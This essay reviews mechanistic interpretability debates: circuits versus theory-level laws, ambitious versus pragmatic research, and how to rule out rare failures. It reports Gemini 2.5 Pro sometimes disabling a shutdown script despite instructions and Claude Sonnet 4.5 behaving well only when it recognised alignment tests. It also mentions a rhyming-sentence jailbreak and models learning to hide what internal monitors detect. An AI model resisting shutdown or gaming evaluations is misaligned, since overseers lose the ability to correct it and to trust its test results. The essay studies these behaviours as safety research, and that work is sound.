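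Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field similarly. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they require an explanation to identify causal processes, not just describe correlations or general laws. But they also consider appealing to general laws a virtue of explanations, and think current methods neglect it. These views are compatible, since a law of training may explain why a mechanism has the parts it has. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) treats laws as mechanisms with exceptionally broad scope, which obscures a practical difference between them. The conservation law covers networks trained on any data, but nobody could use it to decide which attention head to ablate.

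### Circuits as a foundation

Olah's case for starting with circuits has three premises:

1. Researchers who start from a hypothesis about the whole model can easily find support for it even when it is wrong, as with the probe that seems to find a dog-head detector one layer too early.
2. Researchers can check claims about a small circuit rigorously.
3. With enough effort, they can break down claims about a whole model into claims about circuits.

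Researchers would then use circuits to settle disputes about all the other levels of explanation. Olah doesn't expect researchers to do most of their work at the circuit level, just as programmers seldom work with machine instructions.

The third premise is the most doubtful. In a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao's 2025 defence of full reverse-engineering, one reader argues that answering even a narrow question about a model with certainty requires complete knowledge of it, because some structure elsewhere might overturn the answer, and that a person can't hold all that detail. The reader once hoped good approximate arguments would be enough but became less optimistic because some components take over when researchers ablate others, and some attention heads work against the correct answer.

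Even a successful reduction may not settle a dispute. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a circuit that reproduces a behaviour is generally not the only one that could. Researchers who find one have identified a possible cause, but they need further evidence to call it *the* cause.

Reduction may also be unnecessary. Williams and colleagues observe that mechanisms nest inside one another. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step or ask how ion channels produce it, and neither description is more mechanistic than the other. Researchers can likewise test some claims about a network without examining its weights. Boguraev and colleagues, for example, tested their direction for a subject's grammatical number without tracing a circuit. Circuits are therefore a good way to check a higher-level claim, but not the only way. They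 are the most useful when interventions at the higher level give conflicting results.

### Principles first

*Interpretability through two lenses* starts from the idea that an explanation should make a model simpler. To find features, researchers train additional networks, which can produce millions of features that someone then has to label. A million features already allow about 500 billion pairs, and circuits can combine many more than two. The essay argues that this adds to the complexity it was meant to reduce. Physicists, by contrast, have repeatedly found a few variables that describe huge numbers of interacting particles. The essay's author would like to find something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models, and takes encouragement from evidence that different models train along similar paths and develop similar neural representations. (The evidence about representations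 has since turned out to support a narrower claim, mainly about which inputs are neighbours.)

One commenter objects that safety failures can be very narrow, so a variable that averages over the whole model can miss them. For example, a single rhyming sentence is sometimes enough to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to do something its developers trained it to refuse. If a model refuses 999,999 out of a million harmful requests and complies only with the one that contains the rhyme, its refusal rate is 99.9999 per cent, and nobody could guess from this figure that the rhyme exists.

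The commenter also argues that a variable is valuable only if we can control it easily and predictably. Temperature meets this condition, since anyone with a heater can raise it. The learning rate does too, which is partly why μP became useful to engineers. But nobody knows how to adjust the overall entropy of a model's activations to make its next word harmless.

The author replied that the second law only illustrated a general guiding principle, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. Such a principle could be useful even if it didn't identify anything we could steer. For example, an engineer can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without inspecting its gears. Nobody has yet found a comparable prohibition for language models.

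The objection about averages applies to much of learning mechanics, because Simon and colleagues deliberately favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees about the worst case. But it doesn't apply to every possible theory. Physics also covers abrupt transitions, as the same commenter noted, and *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, a report on an April 2026 workshop, describes theoretical work on rare failures and on detecting rare signals inside models.

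### Does an explanation have to be short?

The essay's complaint about millions of features depends on the assumption that a good explanation is short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) defend this assumption in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, arguing that, at least so far, people have understood only what they can describe compactly. A tic-tac-toe player who follows three rules will never lose, although there are 255,168 possible games. No one knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, and anyone who learns a few will still be missing many others that matter.

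Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be at least as hard to compress, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song features red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a network that uses them has to store them. By contrast, the code that trains an image classifier can be shorter than 100 lines. They conclude that, for now, we understand a network best through its architecture, its objective (the loss it minimises) and its learning rule. They likewise advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

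This supports theory-level explanation, but they also warn against the comparison with gases. Gas particles are interchangeable and retain little of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole history, so a few averages may never describe what a brain computes. The warning also applies to trained networks whose neurons serve different functions, but it applies less to a theory that predicts only the loss or the course of training.

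Researchers can know how a network was trained without knowing how it computes its answers. Nanda and colleagues chose the architecture, objective and learning rule of their small transformer, but they still had to examine its internals to discover that it added by rotation.

"Short" can also mean several things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description given what we already know, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. A table of every answer for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries and takes about 87,000 bits to write out, but a one-line program can print it. The table is therefore very short by the last measure, yet reading it wouldn't teach anyone how the transformer works.

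Lillicrap and Kording allowed that researchers might one day find a useful language for describing trained networks. Their test was whether people could use it to build a powerful network without training. In 2021, researchers met a version of this test for one small part of a vision network by building curve detectors by hand. The design used only a few ideas because most of the circuit consisted of rotated copies. Parts of a network may therefore have short explanations even if the whole network doesn't.

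### More than a truce

Simon and colleagues argue that circuit research and theory each supply what the other lacks. Circuit researchers can say what a feature means, but they rely on assumptions they can't yet justify, such as that features are directions in activation space. Theorists can work out when such assumptions should hold, but many of their models use data too simple to produce interesting features. Circuit research gives theorists better phenomena to explain, such as the wave patterns found in networks trained to add.

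It is hard to dispute that the approaches are complementary, but agreeing on this commits researchers to little. Two groups could call their work complementary and still ignore each other's results. The claim also doesn't help funders choose between them. Barez and colleagues describe the division of resources between approaches as an open, non-technical challenge.

A better test is whether a result at one level changes what people working at the other level believe or do, in a way that could have turned out differently. There are a few modest examples. The circles in addition networks showed that neural collapse doesn't hold everywhere. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, the family of architectures that includes Mamba. The evidence would be stronger if theorists predicted which features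 a network will contain and someone used the prediction to find features that existing tools miss.

PIRAMID, a research division of Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) launched in 2026, is organised around this kind of exchange. *Introducing PIRAMID* describes three teams. One develops theories of how networks learn structure, another builds interpretability tools on those theories, and the third makes artificial datasets with known underlying features. If a tool finds tangled features where the theory predicted a clean hierarchy, the theory, the tool or the dataset must be wrong. The theory team aimed to show within months that a statistic derived from theory can predict a change in a network's abilities, first in a toy model and then in a real one. Success on artificial data alone would be less convincing, since natural text may lack the structure built into the datasets.

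### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Pragmatists would rather choose a problem first and then use whichever method solves it. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier worked out how the small transformer adds by rotation. In an interview on the race to read AI minds, he said that networks had proved too messy to understand well enough to give robust guarantees. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead".

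The team argues that complete understanding remains far off, but that partial understanding has already proved useful. Researchers also fool themselves easily, so they should measure progress on a "proxy task", a test that stands in for the problem they care about. They should try simple methods before complicated ones.

The team draws on its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders more accurate without knowing what a given improvement was worth. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on sparse features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and found that they generally didn't.

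Its main success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0 per cent of Anthropic's alignment tests, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This made the test more informative, although it did not explain how the model recognises tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda noted that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

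Gao places more value on complete understanding, arguing that developers who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Future systems may differ greatly from current ones, so Gao prefers to look for knowledge that will still apply to them. Gao compares the choice to debugging software, where a programmer can print a few values and guess at the fault, or use a debugger and discover several wrong assumptions at once.

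Gao also thinks that ambitious research has good ways to measure progress. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits for behaviours of similar complexity. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. A circuit in one of the new models, whose weights are mostly zero, had about six channels and neurons. But the new models were trained to be easy to interpret, as Gao concedes, so the comparison doesn't show that circuits in ordinary models have become easier to understand.

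Some also worry that proxy tasks will distort the research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work judged against simple methods survives by improving a score, whether or not it produces understanding. Another reader of Gao's post notes that using a signal from inside a model to shape its behaviour also rewards the model for hiding what the signal detects. Google DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to find it. The team also wants some people to keep doing open-ended science, but thinks too many already prefer it.

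The pragmatic and ambitious camps are closer than their names imply. The reader who called complete understanding unattainable likes most ambitious projects, and suspects that they become pragmatic once researchers accept partial answers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about time. Barez and colleagues judge pragmatic work easier to apply to large models and likely to produce useful results sooner, but consider ambitious work more robust if a model is deceptive. These are judgements, because no one has yet compared the two approaches over the years that ambitious research may need.

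### Debugging one failure

Google DeepMind's team found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and its instructions warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

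This failure needed an explanation of one model's behaviour in one situation. A law about many networks would have been too general, and finding a circuit would have taken much more work without obviously adding anything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that researchers should start with tests like these, which take little work.

Simple behavioural tests are enough only when the possible causes would produce different behaviour. A confused model would comply after the clarification, but so might one that had recognised the test. Sonnet 4.5 shows that the second possibility is real. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to look inside the model, at least for a direction in its activations and perhaps for a circuit. To prevent the same failure in later models, they also need to know what in training caused it.

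### Predicting the next model

Developers planning a model need theory-level explanation, because the model has no circuits to inspect yet. They already know the planned architecture, data, objective and learning rule, so they can use a scaling law to forecast the model's loss and μP to choose its learning rate. Predicting averages is a strength for this purpose, because a company deciding how much computing power to buy cares about overall performance.

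A forecast of the loss isn't enough to predict which behaviours will appear. Barez and colleagues describe a programme, Interpretability Across Time, which aims to predict them before training ends and to change the training if necessary. They cite one study that used activations measured before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned a model would be afterwards, and another in which internal features sometimes revealed misalignment before behavioural tests did. Such measurements combine the two levels, because researchers look inside an early version of a model to predict a later one.

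Circuits can also help show where a trend might break, as induction heads do between one-layer and two-layer models. But a circuit finding applies to the next model only to the extent that universality holds, meaning that different models form similar circuits.

### Ruling out a rare dangerous behaviour

Testing alone can't establish that a behaviour never occurs. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that answers a million similar requests a day could fail 300 times. This bound assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't recognise them.

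Theories of average behaviour don't help much either, because averages can hide individual cases. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend ambitious interpretability to anyone whose long-term goal is to guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. Olah similarly wants to be able to claim that a model will never lie, and speculates that researchers might get there by going through a complete list of the model's features.

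Current tests of circuits don't come close to supporting such a claim, partly because they too rely on averages. A circuit could leave out the mechanism behind a behaviour that occurs on one prompt in a million and still score almost perfectly. In small networks, researchers can sometimes replace averages with proofs. Wu and colleagues proved that many of their networks were at least 95 per cent accurate on pairs of permutations of five objects. But there are 14,400 such pairs, so a guarantee of exactly 95 per cent allows errors on up to 720 of them.

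Ruling out a behaviour also takes theory. A researcher can't tell from a list of features whether it is complete, and researchers still don't agree on what a feature is. The physicists and interpretability researchers at the 2026 workshop hoped that statistical physics could eventually support high-confidence guarantees. These would be weaker than Olah's "never", but might not require inspecting every feature.
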